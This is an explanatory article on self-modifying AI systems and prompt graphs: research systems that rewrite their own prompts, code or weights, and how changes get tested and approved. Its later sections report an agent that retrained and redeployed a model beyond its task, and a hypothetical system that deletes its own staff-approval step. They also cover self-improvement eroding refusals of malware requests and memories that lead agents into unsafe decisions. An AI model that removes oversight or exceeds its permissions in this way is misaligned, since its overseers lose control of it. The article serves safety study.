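# Self-modifying AI systems and prompt graphs: testing and approving changes before deployment

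## What self-modifying AI systems and prompt graphs are

A self-modifying AI system changes the prompts, graph, memory, tools, code or weights that determine its own later behaviour. Such systems usually build on a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. Many of their changes affect only the material around the model, such as its written instructions, the stored notes or the order of steps. The steps often form a prompt graph, which is a program made of model calls, each with its own prompt, and links that determine where each output goes and what runs next.

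The system keeps such a change, so the change can help or harm every later task. The usual remedy, borrowed from software engineering, is to test the change in an isolated copy and release it only after someone with authority over the release approves it. In *Self-Modifying Agent Graphs Need a Governed Meta-Layer*, a two-sentence course note, YeckehZaare (2026) argues that a system that changes its prompts, tools or topology is modifying its own executable design, and so needs sandboxed trials, approval and a way to undo changes. The note offers no evidence for this, so the case for it depends on how these systems work and how they fail.

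### Weights and scaffold

A language model consists of weights, often billions of numbers, that are set during training and normally stay the same while people use the model. On its own, the model only turns text into text. To look up an order or send a payment, it needs a scaffold, which is everything around the model that makes it an agent, including prompts, tools, memory and control code.

Many engineers say "harness" instead of "scaffold". Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* distinguishes the two. It defines scaffolding as the system prompt, tool descriptions and output format, and the harness as the loop that calls the model, handles its tool calls and decides when to stop. "Scaffold" in the broad sense covers both. The internet company Cloudflare says a harness usually includes memory and approval flows, and it also publishes an experimental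 agent that edits its own harness. An agent with free access to its harness may therefore be able to edit the step where a person could refuse approval.

A prompt is the text the model receives, which normally combines standing instructions with material for the current task. A plan is a list of steps the system writes before acting, and which it may afterwards discard or keep as a template. A memory file holds text the system stores during one task and reads in another. A tool is a function, such as a database search or a bank transfer, that the model calls by writing a request in a fixed format. The control code executes the request and returns the result.

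Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, put these parts into a formula. An agent system is Π = (Γ, ψ, C, W), where Γ is the architecture that connects the nodes, ψ the model at each node, C the context (prompt and memory) and W the tools. Self-modification is then a function *f* that takes the present system, the record τ of what it did and some feedback *r*, and returns a new system:

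*f*(Π, τ, *r*) = Π′

Any of the four parts may differ between Π and Π′. Π′ depends on both Π and the feedback *r*, so misleading feedback alone can produce a bad Π′.

Earlier self-improving systems changed ψ, the model's weights, by training the model further on its own outputs. More recently, models have edited their weights directly, without training. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave an open 27-billion-weight model access to its own weights and graded answers, and blocked all training. Its best edit raised its accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 mathematics problems it had not seen. A 9-billion-weight model from the same family, given the same task and tools, submitted an edit that lowered its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. These results come from one preprint on one model family. The methods with a longer record change the scaffold or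 retrain the model in the ordinary way.

### Prompt graphs

Each node of a prompt graph does one piece of work, usually a model call, though it can also be ordinary code. Links between nodes can branch, run in parallel, or loop back to retry a node.

The term is loose. Macedo (2026), in *What makes prompts a graph*, found "graph" in use for at least three different things: the pattern of intermediate thoughts a model generates on one problem, the shape that a free conversation among several agents happens to take, and the artifact that an engineer draws or codes and a runtime executes. Macedo reserves "prompt graph engineering" for work on the artifact and sets four conditions:

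- Someone can list the nodes and links without running the system.
- The structure can change without a rewrite of the prompts, and the prompts without a rewrite of the structure.
- A runtime executes the graph itself.
- The graph exists as an object beyond any single run, so that people or programs can inspect it and compare versions.

LangGraph, a framework for building such graphs, meets all four. The subagents of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, do not, because the main model chooses during the run which subagent works next. Working alone, Macedo classified six systems from their documentation, and no second rater has repeated the classification.

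Other writers say "workflow", "pipeline" or, where the nodes are themselves agents, "agent graph". *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (Yue, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) groups these and several other terms under "agentic computation graph". Whether the graph is explicit matters more than what it is called. Macedo points out that when the flow is buried in an opaque script or in the turns of a conversation, engineers can't inspect it when it fails or version it when it changes. A person asked to approve a change would also have no before and after versions to compare.

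### A refund system that changes itself

For example, an online shop could handle refund requests with a prompt graph of six nodes. The first classifies the customer's message as damaged goods, late delivery or a change of mind. The second finds the passage of the shop's refund policy that applies. In the third, a model reads the message, the order and the policy passage, and decides whether to refund and how much. If the refund is above $100, the fourth node sends it to a member of staff for approval, and the run waits for the answer. The fifth node pays the refund, and the sixth writes the reply. Refunds of $100 or less go from the decision straight to payment, and refusals go straight to the reply.

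Suppose the shop lets this system revise itself, with its past cases and the customers' satisfaction scores as feedback.

The system might reword a prompt. The deciding node has an instruction to refuse damage claims without a photograph. Those refusals often get low scores, so the system rewrites the instruction to ask for a photograph only when the description is unclear. The graph's structure doesn't change, but the shop now pays some damage claims without seeing a photograph.

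If staff take a day to answer and customers give low ratings because of the delay, the system might delete the link from the decision to staff approval and send every granted refund directly to payment. The prompts stay the same, but the shop now pays a $900 refund without a person reviewing it.

Third, the system could add a tool by writing a function that fetches the carrier's delivery record and attaching that function to the deciding node. Decisions about late parcels would improve, but the node would also take in whatever text another company's server returns.

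The system can also change its behavior by saving a lesson in its memory file. For example, after one angry exchange ends well, it might save a note that customers who mention a lawyer should get a full refund. The prompts, links and tools stay the same, but the deciding node reads the note with each new case, so any customer who discovers the rule can get a refund by mentioning a lawyer.

Yue and colleagues distinguish changes inside a node, to its prompt, tool descriptions or choice of model, from changes to the structure, meaning the links and routing. They stress that the two interact, because the structure determines what information each node receives. In the shop, the deciding prompt might contain the sentence "staff will check large amounts, so lean towards yes". This is sensible while the link to staff exists. If a change removes that link, the prompt will still favour approving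 large amounts, but staff will no longer check them. A reviewer who reads only the changed lines will miss the problem, because the prompt itself hasn't changed.

### Changes for one task and changes that last

A branch that an engineer wrote in advance, such as "if the policy search finds nothing, search once more", is part of the design, so following it is not a self-change. Yue and colleagues distinguish between the reusable template, the graph that a particular run uses, and the trace, which records what happened in that run. A system can change the graph for just one run. For example, the refund system might add a translation node to answer a message in Portuguese, then remove it, so that the next request uses the original template.

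A persistent change affects tasks after the one in which the system made it. Gao and colleagues' definition of a self-evolving agent requires that its updates have a lasting effect on its behavior, beyond following a passing instruction. They also describe full self-evolution without human intervention as an aspiration rather than the present norm.

Changes outside the weights can be temporary or persistent. Fan and colleagues contrast weights with prompts because a prompt is gone once the task changes. That is true of what a user types into a chat window, but not of a system prompt that the scaffold saves and reloads for every customer, or of a memory file, which exists to carry text from one task to the next. One-off changes can also do damage, since a single run that bypasses the staff can pay out money the shop never recovers. The damage from a persistent change recurs with each new case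 until someone notices, and later changes may build on it.

When a change to a system would persist, the version now in use is called the incumbent, and a changed version that might replace it is called a candidate. The proposer, usually a language model, writes candidates. The acceptance rule is the stated test that a candidate's results must pass before it can go forward. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a self-improving system in which the proposer supplies a candidate, an evaluation program compares it with the incumbent, and a gate either adopts the candidate or keeps the incumbent.

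The shop's acceptance rule might require the candidate to decide more cases correctly than the incumbent on 200 old requests with known right answers, and never to pay a refund above $100 without staff approval. The second requirement is an invariant, a property that must hold in every version. The trial takes place in a sandbox, an isolated environment without access to live systems, credentials or the answers, so no real refunds are paid. A regression is a request that the incumbent handles correctly and the candidate does not. A candidate can introduce several regressions and still decide more cases correctly overall. A candidate that passes the rule still needs approval, a decision by someone or something with authority outside the candidate, before it goes into service. If the release goes badly, rollback returns the shop to an earlier version.

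### From proof to testing

The idea of a machine that rewrites its instructions is about as old as the computer. In 1947, a year before the first stored-program electronic computer ran, the mathematician Alan Turing lectured in London on the Automatic Computing Engine, which had not yet been built. The University of Auckland's *Alan Turing* timeline lists this as the first public lecture to mention computer intelligence. One programming technique in the lecture involved a modest form of self-modification. The program computes a 0 or a 1 and adds it to a stored instruction, which changes what that instruction does when the machine reaches it, but the programmer has foreseen both outcomes.

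Turing then imagined programs, or "instruction tables", that could modify themselves "if good reason arose". The instructions might eventually change beyond recognition while the machine still did worthwhile calculations, perhaps more efficiently. Turing compared such a machine to a pupil who had learnt much from a master and added much more by independent work. Fan and colleagues open their paper with Turing's remark that altering its own instructions gives a machine the mechanism for learning from experience. They leave out the end of his sentence, which adds that this "of course does not get us very far".

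The lecture left open what would count as a good reason. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, gave the strictest possible answer, which is a mathematical proof. The Gödel machine is a theoretical design, named after the logician Kurt Gödel. Its initial program contains a problem solver, which deals with the task, and a proof searcher. It also contains axioms that describe the hardware, the program itself, whatever its designers know about the environment, and a utility function *u*, for instance the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life. The searcher generates pairs, each made of a possible rewrite and a proof, until it has proved for some time *t* that

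*u*(switch to the rewrite at *t*) > *u*(leave the program as it is at *t*)

Only then does the machine run the rewrite, which may replace any part of the program, including the searcher.

The right-hand side includes the value of every better rewrite the search might find later, because leaving the program as it is means continuing to search. The proof therefore has to show that switching now is better than continuing to search, which is a stronger claim than that the rewrite is better than the current program. From this Schmidhuber derives that each self-change is globally optimal, given the utility function and consistent axioms. The proof only has to show which utility is larger, without calculating either. For example, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of one of the searcher's own subroutines is worth the brief time the change takes.

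Schmidhuber acknowledges that even a machine with unlimited resources must pass over some real improvements, because any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements that it cannot prove. A realistic machine must also pass over improvements that it cannot prove useful within its time and memory.

For a system built on a language model, the difficulty starts earlier, with the axioms. To prove that the reworded photograph rule is better, the shop would need a formal account of what its customers write and how many of them lie. It would also have to derive the model's response to the new sentence from billions of weights, and have a formula that weighs refusing an honest customer against paying a fraudulent claim. The Gödel machine's axioms can describe the environment in probabilities, so randomness alone doesn't prevent a proof. Wu and colleagues also attribute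 the difficulty to obtaining the required model and proof for a complex learning system, rather than to a conflict between formal reasoning and randomness. Such proofs are infeasible in practice, although no theorem rules them out for every change of this kind.

Builders therefore test the candidate by running it. The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 replaces the proof with empirical tests, and Wu and colleagues replace it with a statistical guarantee. Both support a weaker claim than a proof would. Schmidhuber's condition compares the entire future with the change to the entire future without it, while a test compares two versions only on the tasks at hand. A candidate that does well on 200 old refund requests may do worse on next month's, or may later propose worse changes than the current version would have, and its test score won't show either problem.

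Formal checking is still useful for the structure of the graph. If the graph is explicit and ordinary code does the routing, a short program can trace the paths and check, without calling a model, whether any of them leads from the decision to payment of a sum above $100 without passing through staff. Macedo suggests that engineers might check other properties the same way, such as whether the output of one node fits the input of the next, whether loops end, and how much a run can cost. Macedo leaves open how many properties instead require a judgement about the meaning of text. The effect of the new photograph rule on honest customers does require one, so the shop has to run the candidate to learn it.

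## How current systems rewrite their prompts, graphs and code

### The shared loop

Systems that test their changes instead of proving them follow much the same loop, whichever part of themselves they rewrite. The refund system would first run its current version on a batch of old requests. Its scaffold would save a transcript of each run, including every prompt, answer and tool call, alongside the decision that staff know to be right. A language model would then read the transcripts of the failed runs and diagnose what went wrong. It might find that the deciding node refuses damage claims when the photograph arrives in a second message. It would propose a change, such as a node that first collects all of a customer's messages, and write it into a copy of the system. The scaffold would run this candidate on the evaluation set, score it, and keep or discard it.

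The next round starts from a version that the loop has kept. Simple systems keep only the best version so far. Others keep an archive of many versions, including some that score worse than the current best, and may return to any of them. In the research systems described here, keeping a version means automatically storing it as a possible starting point, and no customer depends on the result.

The proposer relies heavily on the transcripts because they can show the step at which a run went wrong. It can't tell what to change from a score of 61% alone.

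### Prompts

Changing a prompt requires no programming or training, so prompts were an early target for automatic rewriting. In DSPy, a framework that Khattab and colleagues released in 2023, an engineer specifies the inputs and outputs of each model call and supplies a metric. An optimiser then searches for instructions and worked examples that raise the metric. Promptbreeder, which Fernando and colleagues published the same year, evolves a population of prompts. A model rewrites them by following mutation prompts, which the system also rewrites.

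GEPA, which Agrawal and colleagues introduced in 2025, makes fuller use of transcripts. It runs a version of the system on a few tasks. A model then reads the transcripts and any written feedback, such as error messages, and rewrites one node's prompt. If the new prompt does better on those tasks, GEPA scores it on a larger set and adds it to a pool.

GEPA chooses its next starting point from the prompts that do best on at least one task. A refund prompt that gets 55 of 100 requests right can remain a candidate alongside one that gets 70 right, if it gets a request right that all the others get wrong. In Agrawal and colleagues' own comparison, GEPA on average beat a common reinforcement-learning method that retrains the model's weights, and needed up to 35 times fewer trial runs.

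### Graph structure

Changing the links is harder because even a small graph has a great many possible arrangements. GPTSwarm, a 2024 system by Zhuge and colleagues, assigns a probability to every possible link between two nodes. It samples graphs, scores them, and raises the probability of the links that appear in high-scoring ones.

Automated Design of Agentic Systems (ADAS), also from 2024, represents agents as programs, so it can invent new nodes as well as new links. A model called the meta agent writes a new agent in code, tests it on a benchmark and uses the results when it writes the next. Zhang, Hu and colleagues point out in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) that ADAS never changes the meta agent. AFlow, another 2024 system, also writes its workflows as code, but it arranges the versions in a search tree and uses the scores so far to decide which branch to extend.

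By 2026, systems were restructuring their graphs as they edited their own code. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a system predict whether a machine-learning conference had accepted a paper. The system started as a single model call. Early changes only told the model to be rigorous, while later ones split the judgement into several stages with checklists and explicit decision rules. A graph that grows inside a program this way may no longer meet Macedo's conditions for a prompt graph.

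### Code

A system that can edit its own code can change its prompts, links and tools together, because all of them are stored in files. The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), which Robeyns and colleagues published in 2025, edits its entire codebase. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) lists it as the first coding agent to do so. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) notes that SICA's designers require the same agent to make the edits and take the benchmark. Robeyns and colleagues reported that SICA's score rose from 17% to 53% on a random subset of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in open-source Python projects.

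The Darwin Gödel Machine also uses one agent for both jobs. Zhang and colleagues reason that editing an agent is a coding task, so an agent that gets better at coding should also get better at improving itself. Their first agent had two tools, a command line and an editor that could only show or overwrite whole files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks a parent from its archive. OpenAI's o1 model reads the parent's code and the log of a task, then describes one improvement as a bug report. The parent, running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, makes the change in a copy of its own code.

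For SWE-bench, o1 also reads the benchmark's private tests, which the agent can't see while it works. The instructions to o1 forbid proposals that suit only one task, but information about the evaluation set can still reach the next version this way. This is one reason to check the final agent on tasks that weren't used in the search.

Each candidate first attempts ten tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and on SWE-bench the strongest candidates then attempt another 140. A candidate enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores below its parent. Only 51.3% of the SWE-bench candidates met that condition, and the rest either did not run or could no longer edit code.

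After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of its SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. Its editor could now show selected lines and replace a single passage. It also made several attempts at each task and had another model choose the best one. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the agent used OpenAI's o3-mini to do the tasks. Its score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The starting agent scored almost the same on both sets, so the gap between the final scores suggests that part of the gain came from fitting those 50 tasks.

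Confidence in SWE-bench has since fallen. Zhang and colleagues already thought it likely that models had been trained on the benchmark. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit which found that frontier models had been trained on some of the problems. The audit also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI benchmarks, now rates the benchmark "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). The rise from 20% to 50% is still somewhat useful for comparing the two agents, since both ran on the same model and faced the same tests, but it is poor evidence of how either would handle new bugs.

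### Gains that carry over and gains that don't

Zhang and colleagues also tested their evolved agents with other models and on other benchmarks. The agent evolved on SWE-bench transferred well. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of 200 SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0% for the original agent using the same model. It also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which was not used in its development, compared with 14.2% for the original agent. Better tools for reading and editing files would plausibly help in all these settings.

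The agent from the Polyglot run transferred much less. On SWE-bench it reached 24.5%, against a starting 20.0%. The more telling test stayed on Polyglot and changed only the model:

| Model on Polyglot | Original scaffold | Evolved scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (used in the search) | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

Zhang and colleagues think these figures show that the improvements generalise across models. But the gain shrinks from 16.5 points to little more than 1 with another model, so the changes seem more like fixes for o3-mini's own weaknesses. A company that lets a system tune its scaffold would therefore have to test the scaffold again after switching models.

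### Choosing which version to change

An archive of earlier versions is useful because the best-scoring version is not always the best one to build on. Twice in the ancestry of the Darwin Gödel Machine's best SWE-bench agent, a version scored below its parent but later led to one that was better than all its predecessors.

The Darwin machine therefore gives every imperfect agent in the archive some chance of becoming a parent. An agent's weight in the draw depends on its score α, between 0 and 1, and on *n*, the number of working children it already has:

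*w* = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + *n*)

An agent that solves half its tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. An agent that solves 30% of its tasks and has no children gets about 0.12, so the machine is slightly more likely to choose it.

To measure what the archive and the self-editing contribute, Zhang and colleagues ran reduced versions of the machine, two of which imitate the approaches of SICA and ADAS:

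| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, search tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full Darwin Gödel Machine | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always changes the best agent so far, like SICA | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| First agent makes all the changes, like ADAS | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always changes the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Without an archive, the system made almost no progress. The other two gaps are smaller, but a single lucky run probably doesn't explain them, because three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The imitations show what each rule contributes within this system, but they don't rank the original SICA and ADAS.

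According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Wang and colleagues published in 2025, is based on the observation that an agent's benchmark score is a poor predictor of how much it can improve itself, and so of how good its descendants will be. One agent might score well because of a trick that later versions can't build on, while another scores modestly but has a clean set of tools that they can extend.

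The Huxley machine therefore judges an agent by its clade, a biologist's word for an ancestor together with all its descendants. It counts the tasks that the whole clade has solved, *S*, and failed, *F*. For each agent it then draws a random number from a Beta distribution, a bell-like curve between 0 and 1 that narrows as results accumulate:

draw ~ Beta(κ(1 + *S*), κ(1 + *F*))

The constant κ sets how much weight the evidence gets, and the agent with the highest draw becomes the next parent. Suppose agent A solves 7 of 10 tasks but its descendants solve only 8 of 40, while agent B solves 5 of 10 and its descendants 28 of 40. A's draws centre on 0.31 and B's on 0.65, so the machine will nearly always build on B, despite B's lower score. Wang and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, a system with access to the true long-run value of each clade could simulate Schmidhuber's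 original Gödel machine. A real system has only estimates, and the estimate for a new agent without descendants is based only on its own score.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps this way of choosing parents but changes what the proposer reads. The Darwin and Huxley machines base each change on one transcript of one agent. The Mendel machine can also compare one agent's transcripts on two tasks, or the transcripts of two agents from different lineages on the same task. Suppose an agent fails a task that depends on ten parts of the scaffold, one of which is broken. A blind guess has a one in ten chance of finding the broken part. If a second task fails for the same reason and depends on only three of those parts, the chance rises to one in three.

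Liu and colleagues confirm the advantage in a simulation, but they set its size themselves, so the simulation shows only what would follow from an advantage of that size. The benchmark results are more informative. Changes to the scaffold alone raised the Polyglot score of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, from 50.8% to 93.3%. The evolved scaffold scored 96.9% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Both scores far exceed the Darwin machine's 30.7%, but the models are newer and Qwen already scored 50.8% before the scaffold changed, so the gap doesn't measure progress in self-improvement methods.

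*Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which a reviewer agent gives early feedback before the full test and evolves together with the coding agent. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), Live-SWE-agent changes its scaffold while it works on a task, mainly by making new tools for itself.

### Making the proposer editable

The Darwin Gödel Machine uses o1 to turn failures into proposed changes, but it can't edit the prompt that o1 follows to do this. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues argue that this limit matters little for coding, where a better agent is also better at editing itself, but matters a great deal in other domains. Getting better at writing poetry, for example, does not make an agent better at rewriting its own code.

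A hyperagent is a single program that contains both a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which writes new versions of the program. The meta agent gets the location of the code, the results of earlier versions and the number of rounds left. Its one-line opening instruction is to modify any part of the codebase, including the meta agent itself. Version 12 may therefore contain a rewritten meta agent, which then writes version 13.

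Some hyperagents used this freedom to improve their own record-keeping. One wrote a module that logs scores across versions and calculates whether they are improving. They also built a memory of past attempts. One entry records that the paper reviewer's accuracy had fallen from 61% to 52% over two versions because it now accepted 94% of papers, and the next entry sets out a correction.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues list the limits on this freedom in an appendix. A hyperagent can change its prompts, tools, memory, control flow and the number and order of its model calls. Although its purpose is to edit its own means of improvement, it can't change the program that scores it, the task data, the underlying language model or the number of rounds. The rule for choosing parents also stayed fixed, except in a preliminary side experiment. They cite safety, the need for comparable runs and the risk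 that a system would game the scorer.

On coding, hyperagents did about as well as the Darwin machine. Their median score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7% across five runs. On predicting paper acceptance, their median test score rose from 0% to 71%. The first agent scored zero because it didn't give its answers in the required format, as Zhang, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, so part of the gain came from learning that format. Random guessing would get half of these accept-or-reject decisions right, and an existing reviewer agent scored 63%. A Darwin machine that people had adapted by hand to the task scored 59%, which was not a statistically significant difference from the hyperagents.

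A separate experiment tested whether the proposer, the meta agent, had itself improved by moving hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and robotics to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Each had 50 rounds to write better graders, with its meta agent frozen. The original meta agent made a median gain of zero, while the evolved ones gained 63 points. Pairing the evolved meta agent with the original task agent still produced a gain of 62 points, so nearly all the benefit came from the proposer.

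This is good evidence that a system can learn to make better changes, though the starting grader again scored zero because of its output format. Transfer also appears to save time more than it improves the final score. The original hyperagent reached 61% when given 200 rounds and allowed to edit its meta agent, while the transferred ones reached 64%, a difference that was not significant. When the search started from a competent human-written grader, accuracy on the full benchmark rose only from 56.1% to 60.1%.

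Zhang, Zhao and colleagues obtained their results with fixed tasks, a fixed model and fixed scoring. They say these results do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement, which would require each gain to help produce the next one faster.

### Weights

A system can also change the model itself. In SEAL (Zweiger et al., 2025), a model writes its own training data and then trains on it. Given a passage, for example, it writes out its implications. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for data that raise its score after training. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way correctly answered 47.0% of questions about the passages without seeing them again, compared with 33.5% after training on the passages alone.

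Fan and colleagues, whose preprint comes mainly from the University of Illinois, do without training. In each weight-editing session, their model may run itself up to 20 times. It can also read its hidden states, the lists of numbers that it computes at each layer for each piece of text. In one session it compared 20 answers that finished with 20 that ran out of space and found a direction *u* along which their hidden states differed. It then edited two of the matrices *W* in layer 8:

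*W* ← *W* − 0.05 *uu*ᵀ*W*

This edit weakens the matrix's output along that direction by 5%, and it added 1.1 points on held-out problems. The 6.6-point gain came from an even simpler edit, which raised one setting by 0.5 in every layer of a certain type.

Both edits address the original model's frequent failure to stop after reaching a result. On one problem, it repeated a sentence 549 times until it hit the limit on answer length. Fewer answers hit that limit after the better edit, so much of the gain may come from finishing answers the model could already work out. A model without this habit might gain little. Every session started from the original weights, so the improvements don't accumulate across sessions. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), an article from an automated newsroom, found no independent replication as of 26 November 2026.

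In the eight sessions that led to the best edit, the framework first tried each proposed edit on practice problems that the model couldn't otherwise use. The model then decided for itself whether to submit the edit, and withdrew in five sessions. The 9-billion-parameter model, whose edit cut its accuracy to zero, worked without that check. It tried its edits only on problems it already got wrong, so its tests couldn't show whether an edit made it fail problems it had previously solved.

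Fan and colleagues want every new version a model makes of itself to be evaluated for safety as well as task performance, and confirmed by a person before anyone uses it. Their own experiments measured only accuracy and whether the model finished its answers, so even the successful edits have not been tested for safety.

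## What goes wrong when changes take effect untested

A change that a system makes to itself can go wrong in five main ways. It can improve performance on one kind of task while breaking another, make the system less likely to refuse harmful requests, apply a lesson from one case too broadly, expand the system's own permissions, or introduce a fault that later versions inherit. A single change may do several of these. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tests changes to an agent's model, memory, tools and workflow, and uses "misevolution" to mean self-improvement that ends in unintended or harmful behaviour.

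### A gain in one place that breaks another

Each part of a prompt graph serves many kinds of task, so a change made for one kind affects the others. In the refund system, the same deciding prompt handles damaged goods, late parcels and changes of mind. If decisions about late parcels score worst, the system might add three paragraphs about carriers' records to that prompt. Those decisions improve, but the model gives less weight to the sentence about photographs and starts paying doubtful damage claims. If the shop gets more claims for late parcels than for damage, the system's average score still rises.

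Faults in code are often cruder. Xataka's *Los agentes de IA están aprendiendo a mejorar su propio software* describes one from a study of hyperagents at the University of Virginia, Microsoft Research and Tsinghua University. An agent left instructions outside their quotation marks and detected the syntax error, but ran out of tool calls before repairing it. A further revision fixed the code, and the new version solved 11 tasks. Any trial run would expose an error like this, but the shop would miss the bad damage claims unless it scored each kind of request separately.

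### Safety behaviour that erodes without an attack

Developers train language models to refuse some requests, such as those for malware. Self-improvement can weaken those refusals even when the tasks the model learns from have nothing to do with safety.

Shao and colleagues' workflow experiment is the closest to a prompt graph. They gave AFlow a starting graph with a single node, which wrote an answer using the open model Qwen2.5-72B. AFlow revised the graph 20 times to improve its score on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. They gave the original graph and the best revised graph the same 160 requests for malicious code. The refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%.

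The revised graph made three independent attempts at each task, and a final "ensemble" node selected one, which is a common and seemingly harmless way to raise accuracy. Shao and colleagues found that this node could favour the more detailed answer even when it was the more dangerous one. In one case it chose code that fully communicated with an attacker's server over a version that only printed a message.

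A rough calculation shows how much a selecting node can do. Suppose each attempt refuses independently with the original probability of 36.3%, and the ensemble node chooses a refusal only when it has no alternative. The graph then refuses only if all three attempts do:

0.363³ ≈ 0.048

That is 4.8%, close to the measured 5.6%. The same model makes all three attempts at the same request, so they aren't really independent and the match may be partly luck. Still, a graph can lose most of its refusals even if the model is no more likely to comply on any single attempt. The experiment covers one optimised graph on one model, which produced the malicious code for more than half of the requests at the start.

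The memory experiment ran SE-Agent, a coding agent that draws strategies from its past runs, on a much more cautious model. After three rounds on 50 ordinary software bugs, the agent refused 54.4% of the malware requests, down from 99.4%. The new prompt contained the saved strategies and also encouraged the agent to use past successes to complete the current task, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed to the drop.

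| Change | Result on malware requests | Before | After | After a simple fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph revised by AFlow | Refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| | Attack succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |
| Memory of past bug fixes | Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| | Attack succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |

Instructing the graph's ensemble node to pay attention to safety recovered only part of the loss. So did instructing the agent to treat past cases in its memory as references rather than rules.

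Retraining the model had a similar effect. Shao and colleagues tested models from Absolute-Zero, a method in which a model sets itself coding tasks and learns from solving them, and from AgentGen, which generates its own planning tasks, and found that every model had become less safe. In two Absolute-Zero models that they followed through 200 training steps, safety declined gradually, although the self-generated data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Extra safety training raised one retrained model's rate of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before retraining. An agent that had trained itself to operate a computer stopped refusing some harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing sites.

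Shao and colleagues hypothesize that safety training is shallow, so later changes easily erode it, and that agents trust their own past experience too much. Their experiments don't isolate either cause.

### A lesson applied too widely

Memory can also mislead an agent on ordinary requests. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes agents that save highly rated runs and retrieve them when a new task has a similar meaning. The new task can still differ in the one fact that made the earlier decision right.

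Shao and colleagues simulated a customer service agent for 100 rounds, with language models also playing the customers. Every ten rounds they tested it on ten requests. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly got much worse. In the preceding ten rounds it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and had learnt to associate refunds with high ratings.

They also wrote 40 cases in sales, service, medicine and finance, each with six past experiences for the agent to consult. None of the seven models made an unsafe decision without those memories, but with them the models did so in 71.8% of cases on average. In one case, an agent offered a gunshot victim reassurance and breathing exercises because that approach had worked before. The researchers wrote the misleading memories themselves, so the figure measures how models respond to such memories, not how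 often misleading memories arise in use.

Saved tools carry a similar risk. Eight models each built a tool for a harmless task and then received a similar task with a security trap, such as an archive that might write files outside the chosen folder. On average, 65.5% of the second tasks went wrong. In nearly half of those failures, the tool was sound, but the agent left out a check that the new task needed. The test didn't include agents without a saved tool for comparison, so it doesn't show how much of the risk came from reuse.

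*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, August 2026) is a follow-up that extends and qualifies these results. It studies skills, which are procedures that an agent saves for later tasks. In its example, a user has an agent install a script that sends local configuration files to a team address, and save this as the standard set-up. Much later, someone asks only for the standard scripts, and the agent installs one that sends a private file to an outside address.

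Mao and colleagues tested 21 combinations of four agents and several ways of learning skills, all on one model. Each agent alternated between malicious and ordinary tasks, then did three ordinary tasks in a new session with only its skills carried over. All 21 combinations saved unsafe skills, and 15 caused harm in the new session. When they replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, the average rate of harm fell from 13.1% to 1.5%.

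Most of the harm in Mao and colleagues' test therefore came from malicious tasks. This is consistent with the loss of refusals that Shao and colleagues found, because they tested malware requests after ordinary experience, whereas Mao and colleagues tested ordinary requests. Mao and colleagues' result suggests that agents with clean experience seldom cause harm when given harmless work, though specific designs may be exceptions. In a closer study of two combinations, the rate was 16.0% without any malicious tasks and 35.3% after three.

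### A change to the system's own permissions

A system can gain authority without editing a permission setting. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes how successive updates can turn an observation into evidence, then into an instruction, a workflow policy and authority over a tool. In the shop, the deciding node might first read "parcel lost" in a carrier's record as one fact among several. The system then saves a note that lost parcels should be refunded, and later adds a link that sends such cases straight to payment. The carrier can now trigger a payment by recording a parcel as lost, although no update changed a permission setting.

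A system can also replace the model it runs on. TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* reports that this happened in tests by Irregular, which describes itself as a frontier security lab. Irregular gave a coding agent full command-line access and asked it to fix an application that was giving users wrong answers. The agent retrained the model behind the application and deployed the new version instead of correcting the application's code. Because the agent ran on the same model, it had changed itself too.

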